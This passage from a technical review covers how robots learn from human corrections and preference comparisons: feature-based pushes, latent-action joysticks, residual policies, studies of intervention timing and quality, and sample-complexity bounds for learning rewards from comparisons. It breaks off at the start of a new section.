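### Correcting one thing and changing another

A person can also correct a robot arm by pushing it, without an input device. Pushing has a problem similar to the glove's, since it is hard to move one part of the arm without moving others. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot carries a cup too high above a table. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. If the robot learns from everything that changed, it also learns to tilt the cup, and the person has to undo that with more pushes.

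More dimensions leave more room for such accidents. Suppose an operator means to move one joint by five units, and every other joint slips by one unit in a random direction. With seven joints, the slips have a combined size of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 units, and the correction points 26 degrees off the intended direction. With 56 joints, the combined size is $\sqrt{55}$, or about 7.4 units, which is larger than the intended movement, and the correction is 56 degrees off. CLIC's cones would have to be much wider to allow for errors of that size.

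Losey and colleagues reduced the problem by having the robot learn about features of the task instead of joint movements. A feature is a quantity that the designer has chosen in advance, such as the cup's height above the table or its angle. The robot plans its path by weighing these features against one another. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly towards the push, adds up each feature along the old and new paths, and updates its weights $\theta$:

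$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

$\Phi$ stands for the feature totals and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Suppose a push changes the height feature by 0.3 and the angle feature by 0.1. The plain rule updates both weights. One-at-a-time learning updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, here height, on the assumption that the person meant to correct just one thing. The person can correct another feature with the next push.

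When a clumsy simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the plain rule needed corrections during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for one-at-a-time learning. The two rules did equally well when the simulated person made no mistakes.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real seven-joint arm. When the height and the angle were both wrong at the start, one-at-a-time learning ended with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at keeping the angle right but worse at learning the height. In both cases, people using it pushed the weights in the wrong direction less often and felt they had less to undo. But they didn't spend significantly less time or force on pushing, so the study doesn't show that the rule saves human work.

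The robot had three features, and only two were ever wrong, so people were in effect correcting two numbers, even though the arm had seven joints. This works only if a designer has listed the right features. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for laptops, it can only adjust the weights it has, and it may learn something about height or angle that the person didn't mean. Updating one joint at a time instead of one feature wouldn't make sense either, because closing a hand around an object takes many joints moving together.

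### Steering a whole arm with a joystick

Another approach reduces the number of things the person has to control, whereas features reduce the number of things the robot can learn from a correction. In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) let people steer a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick, without switching between modes. Each axis produces a coordinated movement of the whole arm that the system learned from demonstrations. One axis might carry a cup level across the table, while the other tips it to pour.

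The system learns these movements with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The first network compresses each demonstrated action into two numbers, called a latent action. The second rebuilds the full action from those two numbers and the robot's current state. Once training is over, the joystick takes the place of the first network:

$$a = \phi(z, s)$$

Here $z$ is the joystick position, $s$ the state, $\phi$ the second network and $a$ the command to all seven joints. The state matters because the same push on the joystick should do different things when the gripper holds a full cup and when it is empty. In one simulated task, networks that received the state reconstructed the movements with 1% to 4% of the error of a standard linear method. Networks that did not receive it were hardly better than the linear method.

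Ten people used the system to position a fork above one of three pieces of food, and 44 of their 50 attempts succeeded. The success rate was higher than in an existing dataset of 24 other people using various kinds of robot assistance, though comparing different groups is less reliable than testing the same people. In a second study, 11 people followed a simple recipe that involved fetching, pouring and stirring. They finished faster and used the joystick less with latent actions than with two joysticks and a mode button. The system had learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations.

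The longer 2021 paper on latent actions adds automatic help that guides the robot arm towards the object the person seems to be aiming for. Ten people completed two eating tasks fastest when they had both latent actions and this help. Two disabled men who had experience with robot arms also tried the combination over a video link. Each took more than five minutes to prepare a dessert with his usual kind of control and less than two minutes with the new one.

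In all these studies, people operated the robot themselves rather than correcting a learning agent. This difference matters because the joystick works well for movements that resemble the demonstrations, but people step in when a policy is failing, often in a state that the demonstrations don't contain.

At any moment, a two-axis joystick can produce only a two-dimensional subset of the arm's seven-dimensional actions. If every demonstration of the plug task shows the arm lowering and turning the plug, one axis may come to control lowering and the other turning. Then no joystick position slides a jammed plug 2 mm to the right. The available actions change as the arm moves, so the person may be able to reach the right position in several steps. But the networks have learned what the joystick should do only in states like the demonstrated ones.

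The studies contain several failures of this kind. In the 2019 recipe study, one person trying to pour flour turned the arm upside down and couldn't steer it back, because the joystick's effects became erratic outside the demonstrated positions. In simulations for the 2021 paper, the robot inferred from a person's inputs that they wanted one of two cups, but the person then changed their mind. By then the joystick only controlled how the robot would grasp the first cup, and no input led to the second. Changing the training to keep more options available fixed this. In another study, where the system learned each person's preferred joystick directions from a few examples, some people got stuck because no input produced the movement they wanted.

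For a task outside the demonstrations, Losey and colleagues recommend going back to the ordinary modes, completing the task that way and retraining on the result. A correction outside the learned movements therefore takes as much work as before, plus the time the person needs to realise that the joystick can't do it. Some people in the recipe study seem to have noticed this restriction. They found latent actions easier but said they enjoyed the greater freedom of direct control. The group as a whole had no clear preference.

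### Learning only the difference

*Res-HIL* leaves the person's controls alone and reduces what the agent has to learn. It starts with a policy that has copied 20 demonstrations and then freezes it. A second policy learns a correction, called a residual, and the robot carries out the sum:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}}$$

The residual is zero at first, so the robot begins with the behaviour it has already learned. When the operator takes over with a hand controller, they still command the arm's full movement, in position and rotation. The system subtracts the frozen policy's action from theirs and trains the residual to match the difference. If the frozen policy would push the plug 1 mm forward and the operator moves it 1 mm back, the residual's target is 2 mm back. The agent also receives a small penalty for the three steps before an intervention.

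The tests used a robot arm on five insertion tasks. HIL-SERL, the system from Luo and colleagues, started with the same 20 demonstrations but learned the whole task during practice. The figures are success rates over 50 starting positions, averaged over three training runs. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks.

| Task | Frozen policy alone | HIL-SERL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
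|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 30% | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 10% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Both methods used the same action space, so the number of action dimensions can't explain the difference. The difference was largest on the cable tasks, where the robot had to route a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. The frozen policy could already complete that whole sequence at least about half the time, while HIL-SERL had to discover it.

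The human corrections were essential. A similar method that learned residuals without human help never got above 4%, even with 100 demonstrations. On the easy peg task, Res-HIL reached only 20% in 30 minutes when the residual no longer learned directly from people's actions. On the peg tasks, the operator controlled a smaller share of the steps with Res-HIL than with HIL-SERL, but each correction still had as many dimensions.

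The method favours small residuals only weakly, so it still allows large corrections. The training objective multiplies the squared size of the residual by 0.005 and the squared distance from the person's correction by 0.4. If those were the only two terms, the residual would fall about 1% short of what the person showed. No movement is strictly impossible, but the agent still inherits the frozen policy's way of moving. Res-HIL took 5.98 seconds on average to insert the vent lid, not much less than the frozen policy's 6.79. HIL-SERL, which could learn its own way of doing the task, took 2.04 seconds when it succeeded.

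On robots with hands, the reduced set can be a stricter limit. Zhu and colleagues trained a pair of networks to compress each hand's 20 joint values into nine, which leaves 32 numbers for the whole robot instead of 54. Their policy learns from demonstrations and corrections in this compressed form, and later reinforcement learning can make only limited changes within it. Yin and colleagues similarly restrict the learned hand corrections to a few coordinated patterns, because random changes to single joints mostly break the grasp.

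Zhu and colleagues' policies succeeded in all 20 trials of each of five tasks, including writing with a marker and turning one in the hand. Every task involved handling markers and took about half a minute, so the results don't show how the policies would do on a task that needs an unusual finger movement. The operator could still make that movement with the glove, but if the compressed form can't represent it, the policy can't learn it from the correction.

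## How good and how timely are the corrections people give?

An operator with a good input device can send the robot almost any movement, but still has to choose a useful one and send it in time. Many learning methods assume that people do both, so they treat a takeover as a sign that the robot's last action was bad and the person's movements as the right ones to copy. The human study in *Q-OIL* checked these assumptions against recordings of real interventions and found both doubtful.

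### When people step in

Eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks. The arm learned with the same method as HIL-SERL, and people took over with a SpaceMouse when they judged it was failing or making too little progress. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps across the 24 training runs.

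To score the interventions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with two value functions. $V^*(s)$ estimates how good it is to be in state $s$, and $Q^*(s, a)$ estimates how good it is to take action $a$ there and act well afterwards. The only reward comes at the end, so with a typical discount factor of 0.99, a state $n$ steps from success is worth about $0.99^n$. A value of 0.90 therefore means success is roughly 10 steps away, and 0.82 means roughly 20.

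People seemed to take over in response to poor recent progress more than to single bad actions. Recent progress, measured as $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task. The ratio between $Q^*$ for the robot's action and $Q^*$ for the best action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened.

This is only a tendency. The researchers' best model, which is based on progress, predicts an intervention when the estimated value has dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps, so a pause in progress is not enough. On data held back from fitting, it predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on the single action predicted 45% of interventions, and 11% of its predictions were correct. The instructions may also have helped the progress model. If participants were asked to look out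 for too little progress, they would be expected to intervene when progress was low.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched a real robot arm put shapes into holes and could push it at any time. As in *Q-OIL*, the timing depended on the preceding movement as well as the current state. Many people waited until the robot had almost finished, but the prediction model usually got better when the researchers removed the distance to the goal from its inputs. They concluded that people pay more attention to whether the robot moves efficiently and in the expected direction.

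The two findings are compatible because a robot's distance from the goal is different from the progress it has just made. Some of the movements in the shape task were also aimed at the wrong hole, which a person can notice even while the robot is moving smoothly.

### How good the corrections are

In *Q-OIL*, the human action had a higher $Q^*$ than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The lower figure is hardly better than a coin toss. The researchers also converted values into steps and divided the number of steps to success after the chosen action by the number after the best one:

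$$\text{suboptimality} = \frac{n(s, a)}{n(s, a^*)}$$

On a scale where a perfect action scores 1, interventions averaged 3.16, further from perfect than ordinary human demonstrations, which averaged 1.91. When each takeover was measured as a whole, 83.0% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success than before.

These numbers depend on a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong. A 1% error in that estimate changes the estimated distance by one step, and a 10% error changes it by about ten. A score of 3.16 is also surprisingly high for single actions. If the robot is 20 steps from success and a clumsy action adds two steps, one for the mistake and one to undo it, the score is 1.1. An average above 3 requires some mistakes that add a great many steps, many actions close to the goal, or errors in the estimates.

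The reference policy may also undervalue good strategies that it doesn't use. If it always grasps a can from the left, it has had little practice approaching from the right, so its value estimates there may be poor. In the states where people intervened, the final learned policy preferred actions other than the ones people chose, and those had higher $Q^*$ values. Yet the people and the policy both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers suspect that they had settled on different ways of doing the task. The measure can't fully separate a bad correction from an unfamiliar one. The gap between interventions and demonstrations is better evidence of low quality because both were scored with the same measure, although interventions happen in more awkward states.

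### What goes wrong when a learner takes corrections literally

Suppose the robot moves the plug too far left at step 20, the plug jams, and the person takes over at step 35. *RLIF* would penalise step 34, and *Res-HIL* would penalise steps 32 to 34, when the robot is only pushing against the socket. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to step 20 by learning which actions lead to bad states, but this takes more practice, and harmless actions in between can lose value too.

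Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, try to locate the point where the robot went wrong. One version of their method assumes that the robot's behaviour improves up to some moment, then worsens until the person intervenes. Nobody observes that moment, so the algorithm alternates between estimating it and learning the values. They tested the approach on 876 corrections from the shape task. Comparing moments before the takeover helped predict when people would intervene, while comparing the corrected movement with the robot's plan was better for inferring the person's goal.

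A late takeover can also be deliberate. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake made training less efficient, because the policy came to rely on help. Their operators completed the first three to five episodes themselves. After that, when the robot went badly wrong, they let it explore until time ran out, and stepped in early only after seeing the same serious mistake twice in the same place. This gives the robot experience of its own failures, but it also means that an operator who doesn't take over may not approve of what the robot is doing.

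Copying the movements can also fail when the person and the learner use different strategies. Suppose the learner grasps a can from the left, and the person corrects it by going around to the right. A policy that outputs one average action may go between the two and drive straight into the can. More corrections of the same kind don't help if the learner keeps averaging the two strategies.

In HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger, the person decides when to take over and the learner copies what they do, so poor corrections can hurt its performance. On Zhao and colleagues' decorative-knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as clumsy interventions accumulated. *Q-OIL* replaced the human with simulated policies of different quality. HG-DAgger was competitive with other methods when the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, but fell behind as the corrections got worse.

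### Late scores and changing standards

Scores arrive late too. By then, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out, the agent may have taken many more actions. TAMER therefore shares each score among several past steps. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, it uses a probability distribution $f$ for the person's delay. If a step began $t_1$ seconds and ended $t_2$ seconds before the keypress, its share of the credit is

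$$c = \int_{t_2}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

*Deep TAMER* (2017) tried two such distributions. One treated all delays between 0.28 and 4 seconds as equally likely. At ten steps a second, this spreads a single keypress over about 37 steps, each getting less than 3% of the credit. The other had an average delay of 0.56 seconds and put 90% of the credit on the last 1.1 seconds, or 11 steps. For an arm that sets seven numbers per step, the keypress could refer to about 260 numbers in the first case and 77 in the second. The delay doesn't depend on the action space, but it multiplies the number of values that a "bad" could refer to.

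Delayed scores can still work when there are few actions. In *Deep TAMER*, people trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling in 15 minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did.

People's standards also change during a session. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were identical to the first, but nobody told the workers. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the others scored it from 0 to 10.

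| Type of rating | Clips that got the same rating twice |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating changed by at least half a point for scores or five percentage points for good/bad ratings. More of them became generous than strict. The behaviour on the screen was the same both times, so the change must have come from the workers. The robot could only move in five directions, so people can rate inconsistently even when the action space is small. In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, by contrast, people rated the same step differently because the dog had behaved differently before.

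Yu and colleagues use a filter to reduce the problem. It sorts each person's scores into a high and a low group and weights each score by how clearly it belongs to one of them. Agents trained on the filtered scores did better than agents trained on raw scores or on good/bad ratings.

*GUIDE* (2024), which lets people rate an agent continuously while they watch, notes that people's criteria often change during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined GUIDE's data from 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, though its plots don't distinguish a changing standard from random noise. Its method relies on the standard staying roughly constant for a few seconds. It compares every pair among ten consecutive scores, which span five seconds, and treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. This gives 45 comparisons. A reward model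 trained on these comparisons did better than one trained directly on the scores when the feedback was good, and combining the reward models of many people made the results more reliable.

### Rewarding the agent for going where people lead it

Four recent methods use human takeovers without assuming that the person's actions are right. *Q-OIL* gives the agent a small bonus for every step a person controls. The agent therefore explores the areas people steer it towards, but can find its own way of acting there. A weak copying term also pulls it towards the person's actions.

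A simple bonus for each step of a human takeover could teach the agent to jam the plug so that someone helps. A reinforcement learning agent normally uses a critic, a network that estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. If a takeover lasts ten steps and each step earns a bonus of 0.025, the critic would add about 0.24 to the value of starting the takeover, and nearly as much to the value of the jam that caused it.

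*Q-OIL* avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task's reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus $b$ to steps under human control, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s, a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

Each step of the takeover now gets a bonus of 0.025, and the jam gets none. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less. In simulation, the method worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version without the separation performed worse as the bonus grew.

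On three tasks with a real robot arm, *Q-OIL* achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than the methods it was compared with and needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, *Q-OIL* succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation learning never completed the task, although people controlled 25.2% of its training steps, compared with 18.1% of *Q-OIL*'s.

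### Staying close only where people are consistent

Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, decides how closely to follow people by looking at how consistent they are. In 20 demonstrations of the knot task, people moved in much the same way when picking up the knot, but differed when they had to be precise. SiLRI therefore fits a model of the human's actions with an average $\beta(s)$ and a spread $\sigma(s)$ for each state. The learned policy $\pi$ should satisfy

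$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is. A second network learns a weight for each state, which rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when it doesn't. A high weight makes the policy copy the person, and a low weight lets it follow the reward. Early in training the average weight was above 1, and it later settled at around 0.3.

SiLRI took at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach a 90% success rate. Zhao and colleagues also tested a fixed weight, which started equally quickly, but performance dropped later as more clumsy interventions came in. They also had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to finish an episode, and the unskilled operator needed 125. SiLRI reached about 74% success across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged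 63% and varied far more. This is weak evidence about skill because there was only one run per operator.

Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality, because people can make the same mistake every time or vary between two good ways of doing something. SiLRI also averages the spread over all action dimensions and sets one limit for the whole action. If a person's corrections are consistent in height but vary in rotation, the limit can't be tight for height and loose for rotation.

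### Treating a takeover as a preference

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, read a takeover as a comparison: in this state, the person preferred their own action $a^h$ to the robot's action $a^r$. The policy's new action $a$ should move towards the first and away from the second, so training reduces

$$g(s)\,\bigl(\|a - a^h\| - \|a - a^r\|\bigr)$$

Suppose the robot didn't move sideways and the person moved it 1 mm to the right. The term in brackets falls from 1 to −1 as the policy's action goes from 0 to 1 mm, then stays at −1 for any larger movement to the right. The person's action therefore sets only the direction, much like a relative correction, and the task's reward can determine how far to move.

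The gate $g(s)$ controls how much the comparison counts. In states where people intervened, its target is higher if the critic rates the person's action above the one the current policy would take. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero. On a task where the robot had to press a bell from above without knocking it over, the gate was highest near the bell, where approaching from the side is dangerous. Fixing the gate at 0.5 reduced success from 100% to 76%, and removing the reinforcement learning part reduced it to 34%.

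Mo and colleagues compared success rates without human help on three tasks, all with the same six action dimensions. For the last row, they deliberately made the corrections vaguer by having the operator only move the robot out of danger instead of towards the right path.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
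| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |
| Moving a sandbag, vague corrections | – | – | 30% | 52% |

OHP-RL and SiLRI did equally well on the sandbag task when people gave specific corrections. With vague corrections, SiLRI dropped 36 percentage points and OHP-RL dropped 16. SiLRI's larger drop fits its design because, unlike OHP-RL, it still copies the person's average action where the person seems consistent. OHP-RL's drop also shows that the quality of corrections still matters when a method learns from comparisons.

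### Ignoring the first moments of a takeover

*ROVE* (2026) deals with a humanoid robot with 50 action dimensions across its body and hands. When the policy is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it, and an operator in a motion-capture suit matches the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators then often hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to get used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows. The hand-pose jumps described earlier are part of the same problem.

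*ROVE* places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage instead of at the start of the takeover, so that the hesitation counts as part of the failure. It then learns an optimistic estimate of each state's value. If half the recordings from a state end with a total reward of −100 and half with −500, an ordinary estimate is the average, −300. *ROVE* gives outcomes above its estimate a weight of 0.7 and those below it 0.3, which results in −220. This is closer to what a good recovery achieves, because clumsy recordings lower the estimate less. The policy then learns to favour the actions that improve on this estimate the most.

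Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitated the interventions, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated.

The evidence that the adaptation stage itself matters is weaker. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced whiteboard success from 13 of 20 trials (65%) to 10 of 20 (50%), with a 50-step lookahead in both versions.

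### Do corrections get worse with more action dimensions?

Corrections probably get worse as the number of action dimensions grows, because the operator has more chances to make a mistake. If an operator moves each dimension in the right direction 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all seven dimensions of a robot arm are right 70% of the time. With 56 dimensions, all of them are right 6% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and many dimensions don't matter at a given moment, so this calculation shows how quality could fall but doesn't estimate the size of the drop.

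*ROVE* comes closest to supporting this view. It attributes the hesitant takeovers to the complexity of the robot's body, but also to the lack of touch, the imperfect mapping from human to robot movements, and differences in skill. It doesn't compare the same operators on a simpler robot. After Li and colleagues made the handover smoother, their 56-DoF robot learned more from interventions than from extra demonstrations. So corrections aren't always worse than demonstrations when the action space has many dimensions, at least with a suitable interface.

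In *Q-OIL*, the researchers let people control only the position of the arm's tip and the gripper, four quantities in total, because they expected full control to make timely and consistent interventions harder. They didn't test this expectation. Even with four quantities, nearly a third of takeovers moved the robot further from success, according to the reference values.

Quality also varied when the number of dimensions stayed the same. In Zhao and colleagues' demonstrations, the same people controlling the same arm were consistent at some moments but not others, depending on how precise they had to be. The need for precision, the view of the scene and the handover can all make corrections worse without any change in the action space.

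None of these studies varies the number of action dimensions while keeping the task fixed, so it is still an inference that corrections get worse as dimensions are added. A direct test could use a round peg that fits without any rotation. The same people would correct the same arm with its rotation locked and then unlocked, and the researchers would compare how soon people intervened and how often their corrections helped.

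## Do preference comparisons avoid the problem?

A person comparing two clips doesn't have to steer the robot, step in at the right moment or work out what it should have done. They press one key, whether the robot has three joints or 56. They also don't have to judge individual actions, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes as hard when a robot has many degrees of freedom and a non-human body.

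Comparisons save human time only if the agent doesn't need too many of them, since each answer gives at most one bit of information. When people compare single actions, each answer becomes less useful as the number of action dimensions grows, as the half-spaces in CLIC showed. People comparing clips instead judge what the behaviour achieved, which may depend on only a few factors even when many joints are moving.

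### From two clips to a new policy

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent practices, people compare clips of its behavior, and the reward model trains, all at the same time. The clips last one to two seconds. A person can pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or say that they can't compare them, and in the last case the system drops the pair.

The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and $\hat{R}(c)$ is the sum of these predictions over a clip $c$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such totals into a predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip:

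$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(c_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(c_1)} + e^{\hat{R}(c_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

In the earlier plug example, let clip A be the jam and clip B the successful insertion. Suppose the reward model uses only two features: how many millimetres the plug goes in, and how hard the arm presses on a scale from 0 to 5. Clip A is (0, 3) and clip B is (4, 1). If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3, clip A totals 0.9 and clip B totals 0.7, so the model predicts a 45% probability that the person will choose B.

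The person does choose B. One training step, with a step size of 0.1, moves the weights towards B's features and away from A's, in proportion to how wrong the prediction was:

$$(0.1,\ 0.3) + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.45) \times (4,\ {-2}) = (0.32,\ 0.19)$$

Clip B's total is now 1.47 and clip A's is 0.57, so the predicted probability of choosing B rises to 71%. The weight on pressing hard is still positive, and it will take more comparisons to make it negative. A neural network has no such short list of features, but the same kind of step adjusts all its weights at once. The number of joints affects this calculation only through the features.

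### What comparisons cost in 2017

For each of eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as perfect simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where they worked better. Christiano and colleagues had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be useful guidance.

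The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, or about five hours of human time, and the results were less consistent. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The Atari games needed almost eight times as many comparisons as the simulated robots, even though an Atari agent has at most eighteen actions and the robots set several continuous motor torques. The robots' true rewards were simple formulas of distances, positions and velocities, while the reward model for Atari had to learn from images of the screen. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that the complexity of the reward matters more than the number of actions.

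Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800. Each behaviour took less than an hour of human time.

### Counting surprises instead of actions

If the reward depends on only a few features of the behaviour, the learner only has to learn how much each feature matters. Suppose the person could give exact rewards for the two plug clips, −0.3 for clip A and 1.9 for clip B. Clip A had no insertion and a force of 3, so the weight on force must be −0.1. Given that weight, clip B's reward means the weight on insertion must be 0.5. The learner can then calculate the reward of any other clip, whether seven joints or 56 produced the movement. For example, a clip with 2 mm of insertion and a force of 2 has a reward of 0.8.

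The eluder dimension measures how long such surprises can continue. Take a class of possible reward functions and a sequence of clips $x_1, x_2, \dots$ A clip counts as a surprise if two functions in the class, $f$ and $f'$, nearly agree on all the earlier clips but still differ on this one:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j<i} \bigl(f(x_j) - f'(x_j)\bigr)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |f(x_i) - f'(x_i)| \ge \varepsilon$$

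The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of clips in which no clip's reward can be predicted from the clips before it. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, it is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Early guarantees for learning from comparisons grew with the number of state-action combinations, so they were useless for a robot arm. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, replaced that count with the eluder dimension and related measures. Their algorithm runs two policies in each round and asks a person which result was better. The number of answers it needs depends on how complex people's preferences are and how hard it is to learn how the environment responds.

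Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), separated the person's work from the agent's practice by putting an interface between the person and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new episode and these functions all give roughly the same value, the interface returns that value without asking the person. Otherwise, the person compares the new episode several times with one fixed reference episode. The interface converts the share of comparisons the new episode wins into a reward and removes the functions that no longer fit.

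With this interface, the agent needs no more practice than it would with a known reward. The number of human answers is at most about

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{g^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, $g$ is the error in the reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate, and $\kappa$ measures how uninformative the answers can become. Doubling the number of features quadruples the bound. Going from seven action dimensions to 56 has no direct effect if the reward depends on the same features as before.

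There can still be an indirect effect through $g$. For one general-purpose algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse, the tolerable error shrinks as the control problem becomes more complex, so the bound on the number of human answers grows with the difficulty of both the control problem and the reward.

### How the action space can come back

The size of the action space also affects $d$ if the reward isn't simple. In the worst case, every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward. The eluder dimension $d$ is then about the number of states times the number of actions, and the bound on human answers grows with the square of $d$. For the same number of states, the bound for an arm with 2,187 joint combinations would be about 133,000 times the bound for an agent with six buttons.

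Many realistic rewards lie between these extremes, changing smoothly but following no known formula. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng et al., 2026) lists how much a learner can learn from $N$ observations of several classes of smooth functions. For one common class with a typical degree of smoothness, the amount grows roughly as $N^{k/(5+k)}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs, which gives $N^{0.58}$ for seven inputs and $N^{0.92}$ for 56. The closer the exponent is to 1, the less the observations so far help the learner predict the next one.

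The theoretical savings therefore come from the simplicity of the reward, which would also help a learner that received numerical rewards. For a robot arm, a simple reward is plausible when only the outcome matters, such as whether the plug is in, but less plausible when people care about how every finger moves.

Wang and colleagues' bound also depends on how people answer. The true reward must belong to the class, and the learner must know the formula that turns reward differences into choices. The answers also can't be too certain or too consistent. If one clip is obviously better, nearly everyone chooses it, so it is hard to tell from the answers how much better it is. The bound includes a factor of $\kappa^2$. With the Bradley-Terry formula, $\kappa$ is only 4 if the clips' total rewards are always equal, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10, which makes $\kappa^2$ almost 500 million.

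Even a perfectly consistent person's comparisons may not show which policy is best. Suppose the person always prefers a clean insertion to a slow one, and a slow one to a dropped plug. Their answers rank the three outcomes but don't show whether a policy that is always slow is better than one that succeeds cleanly half the time and drops the plug the other half. Wang and colleagues prove that in such cases the best policy can remain undetermined however many comparisons the person makes.

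### As efficient as direct rewards?

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, September 2026) removes $\kappa$ from the most important part of such a bound. In a bandit problem, each decision takes one step and doesn't affect the next. In each round, the paper's algorithm chooses two options and a person says which is better. The algorithm favours pairs in which both options look good but the difference between them is still uncertain.

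As the algorithm improves, both options get close to the best one. Their rewards are then nearly equal, which is where a small difference changes the person's choice the most. For linear rewards with $d$ features, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most about

$$2d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term grows at the same rate as it would if the learner received numerical rewards, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. In this sense, comparisons can be as efficient as direct rewards.

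The second term can be very large, however. With ten features and rewards that differ by up to 10, it is about 22 million, and the first term exceeds it only after roughly a trillion rounds. This reflects the loose bound more than the algorithm's actual behavior. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm did at least as well as earlier methods.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, that rewards are bounded, and that the reward class contains the true reward. They leave open how to run the algorithm efficiently for general reward classes. A bandit problem also involves no sequence of actions, and its options can themselves be actions. If a linear reward depends separately on all 56 joint values of a robot, $d$ is 56.

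### One answer for a whole clip

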